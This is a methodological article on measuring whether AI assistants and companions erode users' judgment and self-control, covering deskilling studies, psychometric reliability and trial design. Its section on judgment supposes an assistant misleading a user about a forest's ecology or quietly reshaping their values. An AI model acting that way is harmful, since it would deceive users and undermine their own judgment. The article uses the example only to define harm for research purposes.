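# How to measure whether AI assistants and companions harm users' judgment and self-control

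## What would count as AI harming someone's judgment or self-control?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and agents that people use for tasks, information and advice. AI companions are chatbots that people use mainly for company, emotional support or a relationship. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, and it highlights two dangers of relying on it too much. One is deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people stop using. The other is addiction, which grows out of attachment to the system.

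Similar worries about digital technology predate AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on topics such as screens, smartphones and multitasking. Its search ended in August 2025 and found only 21 papers on AI, which relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. For the older technologies, the broadest reviews often found trivial effects on mental performance and judged fears of "digital dementia" vastly overstated. AI could have different effects because it can take over reasoning as well as remembering. Testing whether it does requires a clear definition of harm.

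### One user, several explanations

A hypothetical analyst at a housing charity writes briefings. In January, without AI, she turns a stack of reports into two pages in three hours, and her editor finds two mistakes. She then uses an AI assistant every day for a year. The following January the assistant goes down and she writes a briefing alone. It takes her nearly five hours, and the editor finds six mistakes.

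The obvious explanation is that she has lost an ability she once had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, using terms from the medical writers Berzin and Topol, uses "deskilling" only for this kind of loss and distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a person fails to develop an ability because the AI did the work that would have developed it. Suppose the charity's briefings began to rely on a new set of rent statistics in the spring, and she has only ever read those tables through the assistant. Her trouble with them would be never-skilling, because she never learned to read them on her own.

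Or she may be able to write as well as ever but try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI assistance makes people less persistent, and someone who gives up at the first difficulty scores much like someone who can't do the task. Her decline might also result from a sensible decision to let her drafting skills weaken and spend the hours she saved on interviewing tenants, which she cares about more.

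Some explanations don't involve AI. She is a year older, and although aging has little effect over one year, it matters a good deal in a study that follows people into their seventies. She may have slept badly or been given a harder topic. Her manager could compare the office's heavy users with colleagues who avoid AI, but that might not settle the matter, because people who already found writing difficult may have been the first to take up the assistant. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking and concludes, for a similar reason, that they do not establish a decline in skill.

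### Judgment and self-control

Judgment means forming accurate beliefs, with confidence that fits the evidence, and choosing in line with one's own goals and values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a close definition in its analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions fail to match their values.

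Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could persuade this person that the land is degraded scrub when it shelters endangered species. It could also leave their factual beliefs unchanged but lead them, without their noticing, to rank economic need above the forest. Or the person could have accurate beliefs and undistorted values, but run short of time and submit an AI-written public comment that misstates their position. A quiz about the forest would detect only the false belief. The other two failures are much harder to score because researchers have no independent way to confirm what a person values.

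Self-control means acting on long-term goals when an immediate impulse or an easier option competes with them. Psychologists now use the term for more than resisting impulses. Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, also count starting a disliked task and sticking with it, and *The ‘Operational’ Definition of Self-Control* suggests that starting may matter as much as resisting, or more. People can fail at either when they use AI. A student who means to learn statistics may have the assistant do the problem set instead of starting it, and a man who meant to sleep at eleven may keep talking to his AI companion until two in the morning.

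*Breaking Beyond the Borders of the Brain* treats self-control as a situated ability and questions whether the brain alone exercises it. For example, a runner might reach his goal when an assistant reminds him to go out, but not without the reminder. Researchers have to decide in advance whether they are measuring the self-control of the runner alone or of the runner together with the assistant.

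### Five things that studies merge

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating a measurement of one thing as evidence about another. The terms in the table are easy to mix up.

| Term | Meaning | In the analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How often a person turns to AI, for how long and for what | She sends thirty messages a day |
| Cognitive offloading | Handing mental work to a tool, whether or not the person loses any ability | The assistant picks the evidence; she edits the prose |
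| Dependence | Being unable to do without AI, even where it is unavailable or unsuitable | She puts off the briefing until the service returns |
| Unaided performance | How well a person does a task with no AI available | Five hours, six mistakes |
| Lasting harm | A drop in unaided ability or self-control that persists after AI use stops, or after a chance to recover | After two months of writing alone, she still makes six mistakes |

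How often people use AI is a weak measure of how much thinking they offload to it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, points out that two people can each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. Ru also distinguishes performing a step from steering, which means setting the goal, choosing the criteria and making the final judgment. A person can delegate most of the work and still steer, or type every word while following a framing that the AI supplied.

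Offloading mental work to an AI does not in itself amount to harm. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of the effort a user hands over, separate from any measure of results. It describes programmers who relied heavily on AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks, and counts that reliance as appropriate. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes interactions that replace mental work from those that support it. In its experiment, learners who received feedback meant to make them think about their own reliance on the assistant later scored close to the no-AI group on an unaided test.

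The table defines dependence much as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes it. People can be dependent in this sense without losing any skill. The analyst may be able to write the briefing and still not dare to. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* tries to capture something similar by distinguishing dependent from autonomous offloading, but, as Ru notes, its evidence is people's own reports of how their thinking had changed.

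*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, a literature survey by Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), groups different kinds of evidence together as negative cognitive impacts. It lists a study in which frequent ChatGPT users reported memory trouble, another that found a correlation between heavier use and lower critical thinking scores, and a third in which students did worse on independent work after practising with GPT-4. Only the third measured unaided performance after an experimental change. As the survey describes them, none of the three tested whether anyone recovered.

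### How wide and how long

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned through practice and apply to particular tasks, while basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are used in nearly all tasks. They expect skills to suffer when people let AI do the tasks they would otherwise practice on. They are less worried about basic abilities, because research on cognitive training has found that people improve at the trained task but at hardly anything else. If practice barely improves these abilities, using them less may not weaken them much either.

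That is an argument by analogy, and Cash and colleagues themselves acknowledge that years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might change basic abilities, since schooling seems to change them modestly. Judgment doesn't fit neatly into either category. The analyst's bad briefing is evidence only about a skill of her trade, knowing which rent figures to distrust, and not about a habit of checking before believing, which could carry over to everything she reads.

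Duration needs the same care, as two colonoscopy studies illustrate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced a detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. During the later period, the same doctors had the AI for other patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by thirteen doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. After the system was taken away, the doctors found sizeable polyps in 30.0% of examinations, compared with 29.7% before they had it.

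Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. They may be right, but the two studies also differ in how experienced their doctors were and in what counted as a find, so comparing them can't show whether the drop is temporary.

### Is losing an unneeded skill a harm?

Even a real and permanent loss of a skill may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what happens to a person in a situation from the capacities the person holds. They give the example of someone who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars, which in their view takes away none of the person's power over their own life. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) goes further and describes building thinking systems that are part brain and part tool as basic human nature. *Position* (2026), which treats AI as a possible part of the self, adds that earlier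 tools often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without any general decline. It locates the danger in unstructured delegation.

Most drivers can manage without a backup for electronic navigation, but a fleet cannot, so the history of celestial navigation is less comforting than the example suggests. The American navy's university training programme stopped teaching the subject in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The navy has since brought it back, and its account of the decision opens by describing a ship thousands of miles from land whose navigation systems have all failed. *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reported that the Academy's revived lessons were brief, so the backup took little teaching time.

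People can do without a skill only while the tool that replaces it works and somebody can tell that it works. The second condition is harder to meet with AI, which gives plausible wrong answers more often than it stops working. *The extended hollowed mind* bases its case for foundational knowledge on a related concern, that relying on AI output will displace the slow learning that people's own understanding depends on.

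Sharma and colleagues make an exception, which is that deskilling does disempower when the lost skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on those values. Judgment consists of these skills, so the GPS defence covers spelling, arithmetic and quite possibly drafting briefings, but not the ability to tell a good briefing from a bad one. The defence is stronger for self-control, since the runner endorses his reminders and they serve his own goal, though the company that supplies them can change or withdraw them.

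Using AI can also lead to bad outcomes without weakening a person's abilities. The person who submitted the misleading comment about the forest could have written an honest one, and would show no loss of ability on a test taken without AI. Researchers will miss this kind of harm if they only test what people can do without AI, and will miss lost skills if they only read people's conversations with AI.

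### The vocabulary of measurement

Reliability is how consistent a measure is when what it measures hasn't changed. One of the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 22 of 96 colonoscopies (22.9%) before the AI period and in 3 of 17 (17.6%) after it. Pedersen and colleagues describe this doctor as deskilled because of that fall. If the doctor had found polyps in one more of the later colonoscopies, the rate would have risen to 23.5%. To compare people, researchers usually want test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a measure ranks the same people on two occasions. A related statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the spread in scores that comes from stable differences between people.

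A measure also has to be valid, meaning that its score reflects what it is meant to measure. The Norwegian trial counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across, as a stand-in for adenomas, which only a laboratory can confirm. The less experienced doctors scored higher than the experienced ones in every phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention that beginners may overestimate polyp size, in which case part of their higher score comes from misjudging size.

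Confounding occurs when something else that affects the result changes along with AI use. The less experienced doctors' pooled detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few of the later examinations. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change. The later patients also had symptoms more often and were older, which alone raises the odds of finding a polyp. The doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have masked a loss. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a reason for further study, partly because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out confounding.

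The standard remedy is to randomly assign who uses AI, so that any differences between the two groups in age, talent, motivation or unrecorded traits are due to chance. The study of Norwegian doctors lacked this safeguard because they all went through the phases in the same order.

A standardized effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores among people:

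effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

If AI users average 68 points on an unaided test, other people average 72, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is −0.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would score at about the 34th percentile of the others. The effect size describes groups, not individuals, so an average loss of four points could mean that everyone lost four or that one person in ten lost forty.

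### Three questions

The Norwegian trial pooled thousands of colonoscopies, so it could test whether one AI tool harmed one skill on average, and it found no loss.

The trial doesn't show which people are harmed. Six of the thirteen doctors detected less at the end than at the start, five detected more and two stayed level. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce about as much variation, so the trial gives no grounds for calling those six vulnerable. People's fears can't replace a measure that identifies who is vulnerable. In a study by the AI company Anthropic, described in Time (2026), students, teachers and academics were especially likely to voice concern about cognitive atrophy, while tradespeople hardly mentioned it, but neither group had taken a test.

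Nobody can tell whether the doctor with 17 colonoscopies has changed. The analyst has one good briefing and one bad one, written a year apart on different topics. To tell whether she has changed, someone would need several briefings she wrote unaided before she started using the assistant, several she wrote unaided afterward, and an estimate of how much her work normally varies from week to week.

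## Why do robust experiments make poor tests of individuals?

To find out which AI users have lost self-control, researchers need a test that ranks people in the same order each time if the people haven't changed. Experimental psychologists already have short computer tasks in which a habit or distraction competes with the correct response, and these tasks give some of the most dependable results in the field. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) mentions a project in which many laboratories repeated the same set of experiments. Every attempt to reproduce the Stroop effect, one of the best-known results of this kind, succeeded, while most other effects were reproduced much less consistently.

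Yet these tasks often rank individuals poorly, a combination psychologists call the reliability paradox. A researcher might give the Stroop task to two hundred users of AI companions and list the twenty with the weakest scores. If the same people repeated the task three weeks later, the list could contain many different names even though nobody's self-control had changed.

### Four laboratory tasks

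In the Stroop task, a person sees the name of a colour in coloured letters and has to report the colour of the letters. This is easy when the word "red" appears in red and harder when it appears in blue, because adults read words automatically. The score, called the Stroop cost, is the average response time on conflicting trials minus the average on matching ones.

In the similar flanker task, the person reports which way the middle arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The flanker effect is again the difference between the two average times.

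In the go/no-go task, letters appear one at a time. The person presses a key for most of them but must hold back for one particular letter. The usual score is the percentage of times that letter appears and the person presses the key anyway.

In the stop-signal task, people press one key for a square and another for a circle. On a quarter of the trials, a tone signals that they should cancel the response. The computer plays the tone 50 milliseconds later after each successful stop and 50 milliseconds earlier after each failure, so people should manage to stop about half the time. Subtracting the average delay of the tone from the person's typical response time gives the stop-signal reaction time, an estimate of how long the person needs to cancel an action already under way.

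All four tasks reward people for overriding a response that comes easily, so researchers use them to study impulsivity and self-control. Even if the tasks rank people consistently, someone who stops quickly at a keyboard may not be better at putting the phone away at night.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

Experimenters call an effect reliable if it turns up in nearly every study and nearly every participant. Researchers who study differences between people mean consistent ranking instead, and they usually report it as an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

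ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between people reflects how widely their true scores are spread. The variance between sessions reflects shifts that affect everyone, such as the whole group getting faster with practice. Error variance is the remaining variation, as when one person's score rises and another's falls for no lasting reason. The ICC drops when error grows, but it also drops when people's true scores are closer together, even if the test measures each person as precisely as before.

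Suppose two tasks both slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average, and both measure each person's slowing with a typical error of 20 milliseconds. People's true scores have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds on task A and 60 on task B, and they stay the same between sessions.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Error in one person's score | 20 ms | 20 ms |
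| True spread between people | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| ICC | 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.50 | 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 0.90 |
| t value with 50 people | 15 | 6.7 |

Experimenters use the t value to judge whether an average effect is real. It is the average divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the observed scores divided by the square root of the number of people. For task A, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √800, or about 28 milliseconds, so with 50 people the standard error is 4 milliseconds and t is 60/4 = 15. For task B, the standard deviation is √4,000, or about 63 milliseconds, so the standard error is 8.9 milliseconds and t is 60/8.9 = 6.7.

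Task A is therefore the stronger experiment but the worse tool for ranking people, even though the two tasks are equally precise. Larger differences between people raise the ICC and lower the t value. Hedge and colleagues suggest that, over the decades, experimenters kept the tasks that gave clear results, which tended to be those on which people differ little.

A task can produce a robust average effect and still distinguish reliably between individuals if the average effect is large and people differ widely in it. If task B slowed people by 180 milliseconds instead of 60, with the same spread, its t value would be about 20 and its ICC would still be 0.90.

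### What happened when students came back after three weeks

Hedge and colleagues tested this at Cardiff University by having students do all four tasks twice, three weeks apart and at the same time of day. They recruited 50 students for one study and 62 for another. The students also filled in the UPPS-P, a 59-item questionnaire on five aspects of impulsivity, such as acting rashly when upset and failing to see things through. After dropouts and exclusions, 45 to 57 people per study remained for each task.

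| Measure | Trials per session | ICC, first study | ICC, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop cost | 720 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker cost | 720 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal reaction time | 600 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Go/no-go errors | 600 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| UPPS-P, five scales | none (59 questions) | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.89 |

By a common convention, an ICC above 0.6 is good and above 0.8 is excellent. None of these tasks exceeded 0.8, even though the students did far more trials than most studies use. Samples of this size leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the Stroop cost was 0.31 to 0.78 in the first study, and for the flanker cost it was 0.12 to 0.61.

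It is hard to blame the students for the tasks' low reliability, since they answered questionnaires about their impulsivity consistently. But psychologists write questionnaires like the UPPS-P to capture stable traits, and people may remember their answers from three weeks earlier. A high ICC doesn't show that a questionnaire measures self-control.

A third study, with 42 more students and three different tasks, produced a more extreme case. In the Navon task, people look at a large letter made of small ones, such as an H made of S's, and report either the large letter or the small ones. They are faster with the large letter. Hedge and colleagues found an advantage of about the same size in every session, but its ICC was zero.

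The students might have changed over the three weeks because of poor sleep or approaching exams. If that were the main reason their scores differed, scores from two halves of the same session should agree well, but for most of the key measures they agreed no better than scores from different weeks. The exception was the stop-signal reaction time, which had a reliability above 0.8 when odd trials were compared with even ones. However, the way the computer adjusts the tone from one trial to the next would produce much of that agreement by itself.

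### Why subtraction makes the ranking worse

The Stroop and flanker effects are difference scores. Experimenters subtract the average for one condition from the average for the other to remove everything the two share, such as how fast a person's fingers move, leaving only the effect of the conflict. In the first Cardiff study, response times had an ICC of 0.74 on matching flanker trials and 0.66 on conflicting trials, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40.

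Subtraction makes the flanker cost less reliable mainly because it removes most of the differences between people. If session effects are left out, the ICCs and errors in Hedge and colleagues' results imply a true spread of roughly 40 milliseconds on the matching trials and only about 12 on the flanker cost. The usual explanation, that a difference contains the errors of both averages, is part of the reason, but the flanker cost had a smaller standard error of measurement (the typical random error in one person's score) than either of the times that went into it, at 15 milliseconds against 24 and 32. Compared with the matching trials, the flanker cost had about a third less error but more than two thirds less true spread.

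When the two averages are equally reliable and equally variable, a simple formula gives the reliability of their difference:

reliability of the difference = (reliability of each average − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two averages each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. If they correlate at 0.85, the difference's reliability falls to 0.33. Average response times usually correlate highly because fast people are fast in both conditions. But hardly anyone makes mistakes on matching flanker trials, so subtracting those errors changes little, and the flanker effect measured in errors reached ICCs of 0.58 and 0.72.

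Using raw response times instead of subtracting would rank people more consistently, but partly by general speed, which correlates with intelligence. Researchers who used raw times to look for loss of self-control among AI users could mistake general slowness for that loss.

### Is it only these tasks?

Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, examined a much bigger collection of 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires. By self-regulation they mean managing one's behaviour to serve long-term goals, which is close to what self-control means here. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* describes the full sample of 522 people recruited online, 150 of whom took the entire battery again an average of 115 days later.

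The questionnaires were consistent, while the tasks were generally less so, and their consistency varied widely from task to task. As in Cardiff, the gap arose because people differed from one another more on the questionnaires than on the tasks. The team also reviewed earlier research, covering 17,550 people in the version published in 2019. In those studies the tasks had an average reliability of 0.61, with lower values in larger samples, so the typical small study probably overestimates reliability. The team concluded that most single scores from such tasks are unsuitable for studying individual differences.

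More recently, a large preregistered study by Huang and colleagues, *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, also found that behavioural measures of impulsivity were less reliable on retest than self-reports.

The psychologists Naomi Friedman and Marie Banich objected to the 2019 conclusion. They argued that questionnaires and tasks assess different aspects of self-regulation and that researchers need both. Enkavi and colleagues replied that the right measure depends on the research question.

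Both points are sound, and they don't collide as much as the exchange suggests. The objection does nothing to raise the reliability of any task, and a score that fluctuates too much to rank people will still do so if it captures something no questionnaire does. But it does rule out treating questionnaires as a replacement merely because they are consistent. An experimenter who wants to know whether an evening with an AI companion slows people's stopping on average has good reason to use the stop-signal task. Someone who wants a list of vulnerable users does not, at least with the task in its usual form. (Even the experimenter has to be careful when comparing separate groups, because, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues, low reliability shrinks those differences too.)

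### More trials

The most direct fix is to make the test longer. To work out how much longer, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, analysed individual trials from 24 data sets, most of them from Stroop, flanker and similar tasks. They separated trial noise, which is the variation in a person's response time from one trial to the next under the same conditions, from the true spread between people in the size of the effect. Trial noise was typically about 200 milliseconds and the true spread about 25 milliseconds, so the noise on a single trial was about eight times as large as the differences researchers want to detect.

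Averaging over more trials reduces the noise but leaves the true spread alone. With L trials in each of the two conditions,

reliability = L / (L + 2 × (trial noise / true spread)²)

which for a ratio of eight is L / (L + 128). The last column of the table assumes the pace of the Cardiff sessions, about 36 trials a minute.

| Trials in total | Expected reliability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 3 minutes |
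| 200 | 0.44 | 6 minutes |
| 480 | 0.65 | 13 minutes |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 28 minutes |
| 1,600 | 0.86 | 44 minutes |

The Cardiff students did 480 matching and conflicting Stroop trials per session, plus 240 neutral ones. For 480 trials, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.65, and the observed values were 0.60 and 0.66. The formula overestimates reliability for the flanker effect, perhaps partly because it doesn't account for changes in people between sessions.

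Many studies use far fewer trials, and Rouder and colleagues warn that recruiting more people does not compensate. A larger sample reduces random error in a correlation, but noise in each person's score still makes the correlation too low. A study with thousands of participants and 50 trials each can therefore produce a precise but wrong estimate.

Switching to a different standard task doesn't help much either. *Attentional control data collection*, which pools many data sets of this kind, found a median ratio of true spread to noise of 0.12, again about one to eight. No type of task did consistently better than the others.

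There is evidence that long tests work. In *Replicate Me if You Can*, people read ordinary text in two sessions, each of which yielded about 2,000 measurements per person, one for each word. How much longer a person spent on long words than on short ones was consistent between sessions, even though this effect was also clear in the group. Pressing keys in response to coloured words is less pleasant than reading, and tired or bored participants may produce noisier data. Participants also get better at the task with practice, which can shrink the effect that researchers want to measure. One survey of Stroop studies found no relation between the number of trials and reliability.

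More trials therefore measure each person more precisely, but they don't increase the real differences between people, and each task then takes perhaps half an hour. That is a lot of time to require at every visit in a study that tests AI users repeatedly over months, and practice from earlier visits would carry over into later ones.

### Statistical models that separate noise from people

An easier option is to keep the same test and analyse the data better. The usual analysis averages each person's trials, which discards information about how noisy they were. A hierarchical model keeps every trial and describes the data on two levels. On the lower level, each response time is the sum of the person's usual response time, a slowdown if the trial involves conflict, and random noise. On the upper level, people's slowdowns follow a bell curve, and the model estimates its average and width together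 with everything else.

Because the model estimates how much of the observed variation is noise, it pulls extreme scores toward the average. In the simplest case:

estimated cost = group average + reliability × (observed cost − group average)

If the group averages 60 milliseconds, the reliability is 0.44 and someone's observed score is 100 milliseconds, the model's estimate for that person is about 78 milliseconds. Such estimates are usually closer to people's true scores than the observed scores are.

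Applying the method to trial data can produce much higher estimates of reliability. The two sessions of the Cardiff Stroop data correlate at 0.55 using plain averages and at 0.72 using a hierarchical model. The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control task battery seemed unreliable by traditional measures, but hierarchical models gave good to excellent retest reliability for almost all of its tasks.

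Those higher numbers estimate how well the rankings would agree if everyone did an unlimited number of trials, which nobody has done. If everyone does the same number of trials with the same amount of noise, the simple formula shrinks all the scores toward the average by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The person whose score moved from 100 to 78 is still ahead of the person whose score moved from 90 to 73. A researcher who wants to pick out the twenty AI users with the weakest self-control would pick the same twenty with or without the formula.

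The models can estimate a relationship between two things without the bias that noise introduces, but the estimates can still be far from the true value. Rouder and colleagues simulated studies of 200 people doing two tasks with 100 trials per condition. When the true correlation between the tasks was 0.2, the model's estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. An older method, Charles Spearman's correction, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.8, it gave values between 0.38 and 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

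Rouder and Haaf had promoted hierarchical models and hoped to report that they solved the problem. Instead, Rouder and colleagues concluded that the models' main advantage, for now, is that they show how uncertain the estimates are. For example, with only a single block of the Cardiff Stroop data, the plain correlation between the sessions is 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.36, which excludes the 0.55 that the full data produce. The hierarchical model's estimate is 0.31, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.82. That interval is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless, but it isn't misleading, because the interval includes 0.55.

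This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether people have a general ability to inhibit responses. Across twelve studies that Rouder and colleagues list, the correlation between the Stroop and flanker effects ranges from −0.05 to 0.23, so people who handle one kind of conflict well are barely more likely to handle the other well. Some psychologists infer that there is no general ability. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* cautions that unreliable difference scores would produce low correlations even if there were one, and Rouder and colleagues think the data cannot yet settle the question. Until it is settled, averaging several tasks into one self-control score may not help, because the average is useful only if the tasks have something in common.

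Other models assume that people reach a decision when the evidence they have gathered crosses a threshold. These models use both speed and errors to estimate how fast a person gathers evidence and how cautious that person is. In principle this should yield cleaner scores, but so far it has rarely done so for the handling of conflict. *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models in conflict* (Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on four Stroop data sets and found that the more sophisticated ones improved reliability in only one. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* describes earlier work in which people's general caution and speed of gathering evidence agreed strongly across tasks, but their handling of conflict, which the tasks were supposed to isolate, did not agree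 at all.

Changing how the data are cleaned also has unpredictable effects on reliability. Parsons found this in *Exploring reliability heterogeneity with multiverse analyses* after processing Stroop, flanker and other data in 288 ways, varying choices such as which response times to discard as too slow. *Upfront design beats post hoc reliability fixes* (2026) suggests that many remedies disappoint because they change neither the number of trials per person nor how much each trial reveals.

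### Redesigned tasks

Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, tried to get more information from each trial. They reasoned that people could differ more if the conflict effect were larger, so they ran several rounds of online experiments to increase it.

One obstacle is that people find ways to avoid the conflict. In the Stroop task, for example, they can blur their vision so that they see the colour but can't read the word. To prevent this, Kucina and colleagues asked for a second response on a third of the trials, based on the information that the person was supposed to ignore. Anyone who hadn't read the word would get it wrong. They also combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which a stimulus on the left of the screen may call for a key on the right, so that each trial contained either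 two conflicts or none. They then turned the tasks into a video game about shooting hidden enemies.

The redesigned flanker task and the Stroop–Simon combination gave reliable scores in under 100 trials. Versions without the game were also better than the standard tasks, so making the tasks entertaining was not essential.

The number of trials saved is less certain than it looks. Kucina and colleagues calculate that a standard task needs 420 trials for a reliability of 0.8, but their formula squares the reliability. Without the square, their own definition of reliability gives about 950 trials. If they used the same formula for the new tasks, "under 100" could mean up to about 225. That would still be about a quarter of what the standard tasks require, and would shorten a usable test from nearly half an hour to several minutes.

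A redesigned task may also measure something different. People who expect a second question have to keep two rules in mind, and Kucina and colleagues suggest that this could bring out differences in working memory or attention. If heavy users of an AI assistant scored badly, it would be hard to tell whether they were worse at ignoring distractions or at keeping both rules in mind.

Tests that don't use difference scores face the same trade-off. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* studied "squared" tasks, which are short tests that add a second conflict to the answer options and are scored by counting points instead of subtracting response times. These tasks were reliable, as were several older tests of attention control that don't depend on differences in response time. But scores on the squared tasks were more closely related to processing speed than scores on the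 older tests were. Rouder and colleagues describe the choice as one between experimental contrasts, which are easy to interpret but statistically poor, and scores without a contrast, which have good statistics but a debatable meaning.

### Perhaps people really are alike

Most of these repairs assume that people differ a good deal in how they handle conflict and that noise hides the differences. Haaf disputes this in *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, a 2025 conference talk. Haaf found that, with enough trials, each person's performance was surprisingly stable over the course of an experiment, and even across sessions. Haaf argues that the effects replicate because they are consistent within each person and similar from one person to the next, and that this similarity is also why the correlations are low. Haaf therefore proposes calling the pattern a "reliability corollary" rather than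 a paradox.

An argument from Rouder and colleagues supports this. Presumably nobody is truly faster at naming a colour when the word contradicts it, so nobody's true Stroop effect is below zero. If the average effect is 60 milliseconds and the effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation can't be much more than 25 milliseconds, or the curve would extend below zero. Task B in the earlier example had the same average but a standard deviation of 60, which would mean about one person in six did better with conflict than without it.

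Real data don't always stay within that limit. One of the 24 data sets in the same analysis, a Stroop task done by 261 people, had an average effect of 59 milliseconds and a true spread of 64, almost exactly the same as task B. Its reliability was 0.86 with only 94 trials per condition. The effects probably didn't follow a bell curve, and a minority of very slow people could have stretched the upper end. The original study compared age groups as well as individuals, so age may account for some of the spread.

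How similar people are on a task depends on the group tested as well as the task, and a more varied group is easier to rank. But that variety can complicate research on AI. If a test ranks users well because some are 25 and others are 75, it is partly ranking them by age, which also affects how people use technology.

If Haaf is right and most people's Stroop effects lie within a few hundredths of a second of each other, a longer test will rank people more accurately but won't uncover large differences hidden by noise. The person ranked tenth may hardly differ in practice from the person ranked fiftieth. The stability Haaf describes could still be useful for studying change, because when people's effects are steady and similar, even a modest shift after months of AI use would stand out in the group average.

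People may also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. *Putting the individual into reliability* found that some people's response times fluctuate much more than others' within the same task, whereas standard reliability calculations assume that everyone's fluctuate equally. It cites studies in which the amount a person fluctuated was fairly consistent on retest. This is plausibly worth measuring for self-control, since someone who holds back nineteen times and gives in on the twentieth can have the same average as someone who wavers slightly every time.

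## When does an unreliable test matter?

How much low reliability matters depends on which of the three questions a study is meant to answer: whether AI does harm on average, who is harmed, or whether one particular person has changed. A task may rank people differently every three weeks and still show that AI use weakens self-control on average. Even a questionnaire that ranks people almost perfectly, however, may miss that one of them has got worse.

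### Average harm

Tasks A and B from the last section are equally precise, but people differ three times as much on task B, so its ICC is 0.90 against 0.50. Suppose that a year with an AI companion adds 5 milliseconds to everybody's conflict effect, and that a trial randomly assigns people to use a companion or go without. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the usual formula for the number of people it needs:

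people per group = 2 × (standard deviation of scores)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference between averages)²

The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists. The observed variance on task A is 800, so the trial needs 2 × 800 × 7.84 / 25, or about 500 people per group. On task B the variance is 4,000, so the trial needs about 2,500 per group. Task A is less reliable but needs a fifth as many people, because a 5-millisecond difference is easier to detect when people's scores vary less.

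Low reliability has different consequences when it comes from noise. Task C in the table has the same true spread as task A but three times the error.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True spread between people | 20 ms | 60 ms | 20 ms |
| Error in one person's score | 20 ms | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| ICC | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| People per group, final scores only | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
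| People per group, adjusted for baseline | 380 | 480 | 2,480 |

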